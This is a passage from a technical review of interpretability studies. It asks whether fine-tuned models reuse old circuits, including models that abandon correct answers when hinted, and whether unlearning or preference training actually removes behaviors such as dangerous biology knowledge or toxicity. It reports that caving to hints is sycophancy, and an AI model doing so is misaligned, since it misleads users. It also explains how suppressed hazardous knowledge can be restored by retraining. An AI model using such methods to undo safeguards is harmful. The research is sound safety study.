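| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8% | 19.3% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.1% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 77.4% |

Caving seems to appear from nothing in Llama when it is tested in chat format, but the same training reduced caving by 17 percentage points in plain text. The chat figures for Llama, Gemma and OLMo come from only 31 to 51 prompts per model, because these base models rarely answered correctly in that format.

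The models trained on only 200 generic examples saw no hints in training. In these models, the eight heads found in Meta's chat version of Llama reversed 54% to 73% of the switches, while random heads reversed at most 3%. So the new behavior in chat format depended mostly on heads that also mattered in a separately trained model.

Fine-tuning wasn't necessary for caving. On prompts where a fine-tuned model caved, putting eight ordinary exchanges between a user and an assistant before the question raised the base model's share of hinted answers from 22% to 69%. In a larger set of prompts, resetting six of the important heads reversed about half of the switches that the exchanges caused, so the base model's own heads can produce the behavior. The effect depended on the chat format. Another test compared the exchanges with the same text without user and assistant roles, on 41 prompts that the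 base model answered correctly with either version. The exchanges caused caving in 46% of cases, and the text without roles caused none.

The activations also suggest reuse, although the study didn't use a crosscoder. Gupta and colleagues measured the average change that the eight exchanges made to the base model's activations, then added that change to the activations when the exchanges were absent. The share of hinted answers rose to as much as 62%, compared with 17% to 18% for a random direction, so the base model already had a direction that could trigger caving. With the direction in which fine-tuning shifted the activations, the share was 87%. The two directions were fairly similar, but the researchers give this little weight because another direction was about as similar to the fine-tuning direction and caused little caving.

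### Swapping attention between training stages

Gupta and colleagues could also compare successive stages of fine-tuning for Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, two model families whose developers published intermediate versions. One stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of answers with a label for the better one. The final stage uses reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks whose answers a program can check. Hints had a stronger effect after RL than after DPO in 12 of 13 tests. The increases were modest, with hints raising the probability of the hinted option by at most 12 percentage points more after RL than after DPO.

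The researchers then ran each version with the attention patterns that the other produced on the same prompt. They did this in the six layers just below the first readers and measured

M = (S_swapped − S_own) / (S_other − S_own),

where S is the average effect of a hint. M is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if the model reaches the other version's level. It was between 0.61 and 0.73 in Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, whichever version received the patterns.

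Swapping any six layers might have done this, so the researchers had set a rule in advance. The six middle layers had to have more than twice the effect of every control set that avoided them and the readers' layers. Tulu failed because two random sets that included layer 17, which contains the main writer, reached an M of 0.63 to 0.74. The researchers then drew 20 new sets for each model, also excluding the main writer's layer, and all of them stayed below 0.3. This exclusion makes sense because the writer's layer belongs to the proposed circuit. But the researchers found the problem on the same questions they used for the new test, so passing it is weaker evidence than passing the original test would have been.

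The swaps suggest that the final stage changed what the readers and writers receive. Swapping only the queries in the six layers gave an M of 0.54 to 0.57 in OLMo and 0.46 to 0.50 in Tulu, so much of the change lies in what these layers attend to. In Tulu, adjusting only the readers' attention to the hint didn't move behavior toward the other version. One could therefore call the readers and writers an unchanged circuit with new inputs. But if one counts the heads in the six layers (192 in Tulu) as part of the circuit, the circuit itself changed how it directs attention.

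### Detecting malicious scripts

In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) compared Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a model fine-tuned for computer security, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The task was to decide whether scripts in PowerShell, a language for administering computers, were malicious. The comparison used 293 pairs of scripts. Each pair contained a harmless and a malicious script with the same kind of suspicious command, so a model couldn't succeed just by noticing that command.

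In Foundation-Sec, a small route leads from one head in the first layer to a few heads in layer 12. Patching this route reduced the average margin in favor of "malicious" from 4.71 to 1.10 but changed the verdict in only 30% of pairs, so the route is an important part of the mechanism but not all of it. Llama used the same early head in 14 of the 18 pairs examined, and its most important late heads were also in layer 12. Fetterman concludes that Foundation-Sec inherited the route from Llama.

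The two models match less closely on individual late heads. In layer 12, Foundation-Sec relied mainly on heads 4, 5, 15 and 28, and Llama on heads 3, 4 and 28. They share two of the five heads, a Jaccard overlap of 0.4.

The models differ more clearly in how they treat certain commands. For one family of scripts, Fetterman replaced the telltale command with a neutral average. Llama became less confident that the script was malicious, as expected, but Foundation-Sec became more confident, so in that model the command had counted as evidence against malice. A list of the important heads would not show this reversal.

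Foundation-Sec was slightly more accurate than Llama on ordinary scripts, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. But on malicious scripts that had been rewritten without changing what they do, Foundation-Sec missed 19 of 153, and Llama missed none. The misses came from a few kinds of rewriting, each with only a handful of examples, so they don't show how often Foundation-Sec would miss such scripts in practice.

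In the misses that the study traced, the late heads still carried evidence that the script was malicious, but the MLP layers reversed the effect of that evidence before layer 13. At a coarse level, the algorithm is still "collect signs of malice and decide", but it differs at a finer level because some signs now have a different meaning.

It is less certain that security training caused the difference. According to the paper, Foundation-Sec was made from the Llama-3.1-8B base model by further pretraining on security texts and then instruction tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is Meta's own tuned version of the same base model, so neither model appears to derive from the other. This doesn't weaken the case for an inherited route, since a common origin is the simplest explanation for what the two models share. But security training may have removed an ability to recognize rewritten scripts, or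 Meta's training may have added it to Llama. Testing the base model would help decide between these explanations.

### Where the disagreements come from

Better measurements would probably resolve some of the disagreements. Under the cutoffs that Pandere and colleagues used for knowledge conflicts, the overlap of 0.28 between Llama-7B and Goat is low. Including the five heads that changed groups raises it to 0.31, just above the cutoff for low. Even if Goat's circuit had contained every head in Llama's, the overlap would have been 0.41, which is still not high under these cutoffs. A verdict based on them would therefore depend on five heads and on how many heads the researchers chose to keep.

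A low overlap also has to be compared with a baseline. Goat and FLoat learned the same arithmetic from the same starting point, but judging by the paper's lists, their circuits share only about 113 of 175 heads, an overlap of roughly 0.48. Because two models with such similar training differ this much, the overlap of 0.28 between Llama and Goat is weaker evidence of change. The study of malicious scripts lacks the base model as a baseline.

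Prompt format can matter as much as training. When prompts contain hints, the format determines whether caving in Llama-3.1-8B seems to rise or fall. Fetterman also found that asking Foundation-Sec to judge a script's overall purpose fixed one group of misses but caused others. On one set of 43 rewritten scripts, misses rose from 5 to 12. A claim about what fine-tuning did should therefore specify the prompt format and be based on tests of the base and fine-tuned models in that format, ideally in more than one format.

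Better data wouldn't remove the other two causes. One is the level of description. The heads can change while the steps they carry out stay the same, or the reverse. Goat follows much the same steps as Llama-7B with a partly different set of heads. Foundation-Sec still uses the old route, but some of the evidence now leads to a different conclusion.

The other is grain, which can change the verdict even at a single level. Foundation-Sec and Llama use the same late layer but only some of the same heads in it. Llama-7B and Goat may both track positions but weight them differently. The choice between nodes and edges is also a question of grain, and it partly explains why Wang, Hu and colleagues and Pandere and colleagues use opposite labels.

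### Which phenomenon needs explaining

The philosopher of science Carl Craver offers a possible answer to this problem in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). He argues that a mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon, and that the phenomenon determines which parts belong to it. Roughly, a part belongs if changing it changes the phenomenon, and if bringing about the phenomenon changes what the part does. On this view, researchers should specify exactly which behavior needs explaining before asking whether its mechanism is old.

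For the hint experiments, the comparison depends heavily on how the phenomenon is defined. If it is giving up a correct answer after a hint, the base model already does this in plain text, so its mechanism can be compared with the fine-tuned model's. If it is doing so specifically in chat format, Llama's base model hardly does it, so there is little to compare. Both definitions are legitimate, but they are suited to different questions.

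The answer for the boxes also depends on which phenomenon we want to explain. The old heads account for most of the ability to answer these questions in Goat too, but for less than half of the 0.16 gain, so a full explanation of the gain has to include heads outside the old circuit. For the scripts, the inherited route explains much of how the model detects malicious scripts as originally written, but explaining how it could detect them however someone rewrites them requires an account of how the MLP layers treat individual commands.

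But fixing the phenomenon doesn't show whether two models produce it in the same way. In the Mary and John miniature, both models produce the same phenomenon, giving the right name, but one excludes a name and the other excludes a position. One could define the phenomenon more specifically by including what happens in patched runs, but then choosing the phenomenon involves choosing the grain. Craver accepts in a later paper, *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds* (2009), that people's perspectives partly determine when two mechanisms count as the same kind. His view helps to decide which parts to examine and which prompts to use, but it doesn't settle which grain to use.

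### The verdicts

The table takes each study's own task as the phenomenon and gives the verdict that the evidence best supports under each criterion.

| | Boxes: Llama-7B and Goat-7B | Hints: base models and their chat versions | Scripts: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Foundation-Sec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the behavior new? | No, but accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.82 | Often in chat format, mostly not in plain text | Better on ordinary scripts, with new misses on rewritten ones |
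| Same components? | Partly: 54 of the 72 old heads keep their place in a circuit of 175 | Largely, if one counts only readers and writers | Same early head and late layer, but only some of the same late heads |
| Same algorithm? | Probably, at the level of "track the position, then fetch the object" | Plausible, but no study has tested a complete algorithm | Yes at a coarse level; no for how some commands count |
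| Only old features? | Llama can use Goat's vectors; new features untested | A base-model direction can trigger caving; new features untested | Untested |
| Main reason for doubt | The circuit's size depends on the starting set | The result depends on prompt format | The comparison model is probably a sibling of the fine-tuned one |

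## Testing whether a suppressed mechanism can be recovered

Comparing components, algorithms or features can miss an old mechanism that the fine-tuned model still contains but no longer uses. In the small Mary and John example, restoring one matrix would bring the mechanism back, but in a real model nobody knows beforehand what to restore, so researchers delete a few neurons or train the model a little more and check whether the old behavior returns. This can work even if they don't know what the surviving parts look like.

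### Capabilities and wrappers

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, define a capability in such a way that a model can have it without showing it. They divide an input x into an instruction, such as "count the a's", and the data x_d, such as a string of letters. The capability C is a function f_C that gives the right result for the data. A model M has this capability if, for every input with that instruction, some layer l satisfies

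Readₗ(M(x)) = f_C(x_d),

where Readₗ is a linear function of the layer's activations. So a model that works out the number of a's in an early layer and later overwrites it can still count them. The definition covers only a stated range of inputs, just as an 8-bit adder can add only numbers that fit into 8 bits.

Fine-tuning might leave the old capability f_C unchanged and add a step g, so that the model computes g(f_C(x_d)). Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper if it is a small change in a few components. They call the old capability strongly relevant to the new task if some g gives the right answer on every input, and weakly relevant if g does so only on the fine-tuning data.

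Since such a linear readout, or probe, can find information that the model never uses, the study also relied on pruning and further training.

### Counting with a misleading cue

The main experiments used transformers with about 3 million parameters, pretrained on several tasks involving strings from an artificial grammar, including counting how often a given letter occurs. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to count b's. In some runs, they built the strings so that each contained exactly one more b than a. A model that could already count a's then only had to add one. This shortcut fails on strings without that pattern, such as one with four a's and nine b's, where it gives 5 instead of 9.

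The method a model learned depended on its pretraining. If 99.9% of the counting examples in pretraining had involved counting a's, the fine-tuned model usually did well only on strings with the cue, so it was probably using the shortcut. If b had been common in pretraining, the model learned to count b's properly, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings lacked the cue.

The models with the shortcut got much worse at their old task of counting a's. Jain and colleagues searched for the neurons whose removal would help most with that task. In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and made the models worse at counting b's. This is strong evidence that the old mechanism had survived, because removing so few neurons is very unlikely to create a way of counting.

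Linear probes gave a similar result. In most settings, they recovered the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's residual stream about as well as from the base model's. The exception was a model whose pretraining data contained few b's and which was fine-tuned at the higher of two learning rates (a tenth of the pretraining rate instead of a hundredth).

The wrapper result also failed in another experiment. The researchers used a program called Tracr to write a transformer's weights directly, so they knew that it counted a's by attending only to that letter. After fine-tuning on b's at a low learning rate, the model still attended to a. At a higher learning rate, its attention changed only when the misleading cue was absent. So fine-tuning can change the old computation itself, at least if the weights move far enough and there is no easy shortcut.

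### Reverse fine-tuning and its control

Jain and colleagues also introduced reverse fine-tuning, which trains the fine-tuned model again on the original kind of data. They fine-tuned models to count b's for 10,000 steps, then retrained them to count a's. Models that had often seen b in pretraining relearned to count a's in 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely seen it needed about 3,000.

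As a control for the 3,000-step result, Jain and colleagues took a model that had learned to count b's in pretraining and trained it to count a's for the first time. It needed 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. The control could already count, so general counting skill doesn't explain the difference. But the surviving mechanism reduced the number of steps by only a third in this case.

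They repeated the test with models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple English stories. The base models could write stories with requested features, such as a twist, and fine-tuning taught them to avoid twists. Reverse fine-tuning then taught them to write twists again. The control model's pretraining data contained no stories with twists. The table shows the share of stories in which a classifier detected a twist, for the control and the two fine-tuned models that started at the same level.

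| Model | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned to avoid twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Another model fine-tuned to avoid twists | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Control, never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Even the control starts at 12%, so this is probably about the lowest share the classifier would report. The comparison is informative only early on, because the control catches up by step 3,000.

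The sample also seems to have been small, since 27 of the 28 percentages the paper gives for this experiment are rounded multiples of 1/16. If each comes from 16 stories, the first model led by nine stories to five after 30 steps, which could easily be chance. Other results make the conclusion more secure. All six models fine-tuned to avoid twists were ahead of the control after 30 steps, although four of them had also started higher. Their loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the baselines never reached.

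### Fast suppression and slow drift

These 2023 models were tiny, and the experiments didn't explain why the learning rate mattered so much. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which every symbol can expand into several interchangeable pairs of lower-level symbols. Then they fine-tuned the models on text that used only half of these expansions.

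The models soon stopped producing the other half, but they could still interpret it for a long time. Luo and colleagues put the missing expansions into the context and had the models continue with permitted ones. The models' predictions stayed close to the best possible, and their internal representations hardly changed when a missing expansion replaced a permitted one with the same meaning. The predictions and the similarity between representations deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training. This is better evidence than a probe that the old rules survived, because the models were using them to make predictions.

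The two processes depend differently on the learning rate η:

time to suppress the behavior ∝ 1/η
time to lose the representation ∝ 1/η²

Suppose at some learning rate, suppression takes 1,000 steps and the loss of the representation takes 100,000. At a tenth of that rate, suppression would take 10,000 steps and the loss 10 million. Luo and colleagues explain the slow process as random drift, in which noise from many small updates moves the weights. This scaling fits the finding of Jain and colleagues that a low learning rate preserved the old capability, since they compared models after the same number of steps. But the scaling applies to Adam, and Jain and colleagues trained their Tracr models with a different optimizer.

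Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, also made the representations deteriorate sooner. A penalty for moving away from the base model's weights delayed or prevented this deterioration. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap between the two processes in a transformer they trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one. So a model that recovers quickly after short fine-tuning might not do so after much longer fine-tuning on the same data, even if its behavior stayed the same throughout.

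### Other reasons for fast relearning

A model may also relearn quickly because the questions are familiar. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) tests this with a control that has learned a wrong but plausible answer to the same question. If familiarity with the question were enough, this control should learn the right answer faster than a model that had learned no answer. On average it had no advantage (−0.002). The test is slightly biased against finding an effect of familiarity, because the control first has to overcome its wrong answer.

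Sometimes only part of the old mechanism survives. *Lost but not erased* (2026) studies speech models that learned one language and then switched to another, like a child adopted from abroad. When they returned to the first language, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models trained on the later language. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than a control that had switched from a third language, so having learned two languages doesn't explain the advantage. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the earliest layers, which process sound before the model identifies speech sounds. The models had apparently kept only an early stage of processing the language's sounds, which is much less than the ability to predict the language.

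Test scores can also be a misleading measure of recovery, because further training can raise them without bringing back any facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge on which always choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time. Even after they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, training on deliberately false biology texts often raised their models' scores. They suspect that the texts made the models more sensitive to biological concepts, which helped the models use other patterns in the test.

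### Recovering facts that retraining did not teach

Another problem is that training on the old data may simply teach the old behavior again. To avoid this, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained the model on only some of the facts it was meant to lose. They first applied an unlearning method, which tries to make a trained model lose particular knowledge, to a set of facts. They then retrained the model on four fifths of those facts and tested it on the rest. They chose facts, such as the years of unrelated events, where knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others, so if the model answers the remaining questions correctly, the retraining can't have taught it the answers.

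They also define what complete removal would mean. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For example, if a model has fully lost the year the World Health Organization was founded, examining its weights should not help determine whether the answer was 1948 or 1949.

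Retraining can't measure this quantity directly, but it can show that information remains. Deeb and Roger report

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining,

with both accuracies measured on the facts left out of the retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods they tested, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They considered only versions that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other knowledge.

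The recovery rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%. Subtracting the 25% expected by chance from both scores would lower the recovery rate to about 81%, which is still far too high to call the knowledge gone.

The results were different for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery rates were below 35% for two methods, one that raised the model's loss on the unwanted facts and one that trained it on wrong answers. The rate remained high for the third, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which pushes the activations for unwanted topics toward a random direction. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so learning some birthdays barely helped with the others. Deeb and Roger suspect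 that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. If so, experiments that teach a model facts and then remove them will make removal look too easy.

They also checked whether their test could detect knowledge they had deliberately hidden. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of those birthdays by changing only the second half, so the layers that had learned the facts stayed the same. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98% to 35%. Retraining the model on some of the suppressed birthdays brought accuracy on the others back up to 83%.

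A failed recovery is harder to interpret. If each fact were hidden in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the rest. Recovery can also depend on the format of the retraining data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that retraining on texts in the same format about other people or things restored forgotten answers, but retraining on texts about the same people or things in a different format didn't. Someone who retrained only on related topics might wrongly conclude that the answers were gone.

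Splitting the data also doesn't work for skills. Learning to solve some programming problems helps with others, so success on new problems could come from ordinary learning rather than recovery of a suppressed skill. The same is true of counting, adding and most other behaviors in circuit studies, so tests of these behaviors still need a control model that never had the skill.

### Same outputs, different histories

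Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, built such controls for a skill. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a second model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on texts in both languages, until the two gave almost the same predictions. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only model in the same way.

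The three models produced nearly the same outputs. But when Lee and colleagues trained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. The result was similar when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division and the models kept addition and subtraction. Since the outputs matched beforehand, the difference must come from something that the original training left in the weights, though it need not be the whole mechanism. For example, the bilingual model might have kept useful representations of Korean words but lost the computations that used them.

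The experiment suggests that distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, copies behavior but not hidden abilities when the imitating model starts from random weights. Lee and colleagues confirmed this with ordinary unlearning methods. The distilled model relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than the unlearned model it imitated, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never had the skill.

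Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old weights only partly before distillation:

new starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

Setting α = 0 leaves the weights unchanged, while setting both α and β to 1 removes the old weights. Between these settings, relearning slowed as α increased, roughly linearly for Korean. This suggests that recoverability is a matter of degree. A model may keep an old mechanism intact, damaged or in part, or keep nothing useful from it.

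At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining required. The results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, a more realistic model. Relearning slowed down, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a test of general knowledge, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the distillation was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

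### Models that never learned and models that resist learning

Filtering the pretraining data provides the same type of control at a much larger scale. O'Brien and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For comparison, they suppressed this knowledge in a model trained on the unfiltered data, using circuit breaking, which reroutes the model's activations on the unwanted topic.

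*Deep Ignorance* compares models whose pretraining data was filtered to remove dangerous biology with models given safeguards after pretraining, such as circuit breaking. In the most useful test, the models were trained on unrelated Wikipedia text, which couldn't teach the missing biology. The model with circuit breaking quickly regained its knowledge, so the method had only hidden it, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. When trained on relevant text, the filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the models with later safeguards could withstand.

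Even the filtered models lacked only part of what the behavior requires. They could still find and use the answers to the questions when the prompt contained a passage with them. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works as well for tendencies such as toxic language, which don't depend on a few precise facts. Filtered models are therefore good controls for studying missing facts but may be poor ones for studying tendencies.

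*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares filtering with RMU in models with 1.8 billion parameters. A model treated with RMU regained the unwanted ability with about two thirds as much training text as a model pretrained without the relevant documents, and a thirteenth as much as a model pretrained with individual tokens on the topic removed. The gap between RMU and filtering grew with model size, so tests on small models may understate it.

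Relearning as slowly as a filtered model isn't reliable evidence that an unlearned model has lost its knowledge, because filtering doesn't set the upper limit on how slowly a model can relearn. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) show this in *DETER*. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data, then used some of the removed documents to push the model away from medical knowledge at regular intervals during pretraining. The next table compares their models with about a billion parameters. The last column shows how much medical text each model had to train on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

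| Treatment | Extra loss on medical questions before fine-tuning | Medical text needed (million tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.10 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 3.04 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 2.09 |

The suppressed model needed about 20 times as much text as the model that had simply been trained without the documents. It can hardly have known less about them than that model did, so suppression must have made medical knowledge harder to learn. A worse starting point doesn't explain this, because the model treated with RMU did even worse on medical questions before retraining and still caught up after 0.15 million tokens. Slow relearning can therefore indicate added resistance, even in a model that has kept some of the old information. Resistance may also depend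 on the retraining method. Deeb and Roger tested a technique designed to make fine-tuning harder, and after trying many training settings they recovered as much accuracy as by fine-tuning the original model.

The two filtering studies also report very different relearning times. The filtered model of Glarou and Jaggi caught up after 100,000 tokens, while those of O'Brien and colleagues resisted relearning for about 300 million. The studies used different models and topics, but the difference in what they measured probably matters more. A model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up its style and vocabulary, and a few hundred pages may be enough for that. To answer questions about specific facts, it needs texts that contain those facts. Relearning times are therefore comparable across studies only if the studies measure the return of the same thing.

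## Which criterion supports a claim that a behavior was removed

A developer who says that training removed a behavior could mean any of these:

- The model doesn't show the behavior on the inputs tested.
- It won't show the behavior on other inputs either.
- The computation that produced the behavior is gone.
- Nobody can restore the behavior cheaply.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. The experiments with medical text showed that a computation can be absent but take little training to add, and that a model can relearn slowly because of added resistance rather than because the computation is absent. A model can also lose the old computation and keep the behavior, as in the Mary and John miniature.

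Checking the first claim only requires running the model. The other three need more, and each kind of evidence helps with some of them:

| Evidence | Absent on untested inputs? | Old computation gone? | Expensive to restore? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Components | Old parts that are still active suggest prompts to try | An old circuit that still works refutes this; a different circuit doesn't confirm it | Shows what someone could edit, not what it would cost |
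| Algorithm | Can predict failures, if it also fits new inputs | A good fit counts against this, but the map may have created it; a bad fit may mean the wrong map | No |
| Features | A surviving feature suggests prompts to try | Shows that an ingredient survived, not that the model can still use it | No |
| Recovery tests | Recovery through prompts refutes this; recovery through training doesn't | Faster relearning than in a control suggests that something survived; slow relearning doesn't show removal | Yes, but only for the methods tried |

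"Gone" also needs a standard of comparison. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for one such standard. Let D be the training data, F the part to forget, Θ′ the model after unlearning and Θ_R a model trained from scratch on D without F. Unlearning succeeds if

Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ.

L is the distribution of models that a procedure produces, since training involves chance. Dist is a chosen measure of distance between weights or between behaviors, and τ is the tolerance. A retrained model may still get some answers about the forgotten material partly right. A model that refuses every question scores lower but behaves differently from the retrained one, so its lower score isn't better under this standard.

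This standard concerns the influence of data rather than a behavior. If the model would have learned the behavior from the remaining data anyway, Θ_R has it too, and a model could pass the test while still having it. Many behaviors also have no precise F. Yoon and colleagues point out that "forget harmful behavior" first requires someone to decide where harm begins, and they would call most such work suppression or alignment.

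### One surviving route is enough

To say that the old computation is gone is to say something about every route:

for every route r that could produce the behavior in the base model, r no longer works in the fine-tuned model.

A single r that still works refutes the claim that a behavior was removed. Finding a new circuit doesn't establish the claim, because the old one may still be there. Suppose a base model can produce insults by two routes, and fine-tuning blocks one and builds a circuit for polite replies. A circuit search in the fine-tuned model finds the new circuit but doesn't test the second route to insults.

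More searching wouldn't necessarily help. A circuit search looks for the components that produce a behavior, so if the model no longer produces insults on the search prompts, the search can't detect a dormant route to them. Even when the behavior is present, a search can miss redundant circuits.

Recovering a behavior refutes the claim that it was removed only if the model already had a route to that behavior. The false grammar rule fails this condition because the alignment map supplied it. Removing a few neurons or retraining on unrelated data is unlikely to create a new route, so a behavior that returns after either is stronger evidence against removal than a successful probe or a surviving direction.

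On the side of confirmation, removal isn't impossible to support, particularly if one can inspect the whole network. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks that decide whether an input satisfies at least one of several clauses. A clause might require that variables 2, 4, 5 and 12 are all true. The first layer's weights show directly which neurons detect which clause. The researchers made networks stop detecting one clause while still detecting the others, using three methods:

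- Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the clause.
- The task vector method trains a copy of the network further on the clause, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original.
- Distillation trains a student network to imitate the original on data without the clause.

Then they retrained the networks on different data. The table gives the median number of epochs until a network again detected the clause 80% of the time. The distance is 0 if the weights of the neurons that detect clauses point in the same direction as before, and 1 if they are perpendicular.

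| Method | Distance from old weights | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained on the other clauses only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 | 9 | 37, but 54% of runs failed |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 | 10 | 14, but 17% of runs failed |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 | All runs failed | All runs failed |

A run failed if it didn't reach 80% within 60 epochs. Gradient ascent and the task vector left the old weights almost intact, and training on other clauses often restored the erased one. Those other clauses couldn't have taught the model the erased clause, so the computation for it had survived.

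For the distilled network, the failures to recover are better evidence of removal than the distance. If the student started from new weights, as is usual in distillation, it could have stored the clause in different neurons and still had a distance near 1. But when trained only on the clause, even this network learned it in 17 epochs, only about twice as many as the others needed. So the computation was probably gone, but the network could relearn it quickly. How clearly the difference showed also depended on the retraining data.

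Nobody can read a language model's weights this way, but a developer can try to control where knowledge goes during pretraining. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes Selective GradienT Masking, which directs what a model learns from biology texts into designated parameters that the developer can then delete. It worked better than data filtering when some texts were mislabeled. But unlabeled biology texts only "predominantly" updated the designated parameters, so a claim that the knowledge was removed would still require testing the remaining parameters.

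### Preference training against toxicity

The best-known case of a bypassed mechanism comes from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make GPT-2 medium less toxic, with pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of the same text. Their analysis treats an MLP layer as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

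Here x is the residual stream and σ is a nonlinear function. The key vector kᵢ determines how strongly neuron i responds, and the neuron then writes the value vector vᵢ to the stream. To find toxic neurons, the researchers trained a linear probe to recognize toxic comments and looked for value vectors that point in a similar direction to the probe. Several of these vectors promote swear words or insults.

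DPO lowered the average toxicity of the model's continuations from 0.453 to 0.208, on a scale from 0 to 1, but barely changed the weights. Each parameter vector, including those of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old version. Many small weight changes in earlier layers together shifted the residual stream, which is the input to the toxic neurons, and these neurons responded less to the shifted stream.

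Lee and colleagues then multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about where it had started, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. They attribute the rise to scaling, which they say enlarges the region where each neuron is active. But they define that region by kᵢ · x > 0, and multiplying kᵢ by ten doesn't change the sign of kᵢ · x, so the region stays the same. The effect must therefore come from neurons that were still active in the tuned model and now responded much more strongly, or from the bias terms the formula omits, and in both cases the toxic neurons were still usable after tuning.

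In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the reduction these neurons explain. In each base model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average levels after DPO and measured toxicity again. They repeated this with a much larger set of neurons, described below.

| Model | Base model | After DPO | Base model, 256 toxic neurons changed | Base model, four groups changed |
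| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The two studies used different toxicity classifiers, so their scores for GPT-2 aren't comparable. The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and about 3% in Llama and Gemma. Most of the reduction in toxicity came from small shifts across the MLP layers, where some neurons that write toward toxicity became less active and some that write away from it became more active.

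The four groups contain every neuron whose contribution moved away from toxicity, which is just over half of all MLP neurons. They are sorted by the direction of the neuron's value vector and by whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. Yang and colleagues picked these neurons because they moved in the right direction, so it isn't surprising that they reproduce the effect, or that they exceed it in two models by leaving out the neurons that moved the other way. This result is less informative than the small effect of the 256 toxic neurons.

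The reanalysis therefore overturns the idea that DPO works mainly by suppressing a few toxic neurons, but not the finding that those neurons persist. Value vectors also stayed nearly the same in all four models, and both studies found that the change consists of small shifts in many neurons. The reanalysis is consistent with the experiment on seven neurons. A neuron amplified tenfold can have a much larger effect than it normally does, so the experiment shows what the surviving neurons can do, not that they were the main source of toxicity in the base model.

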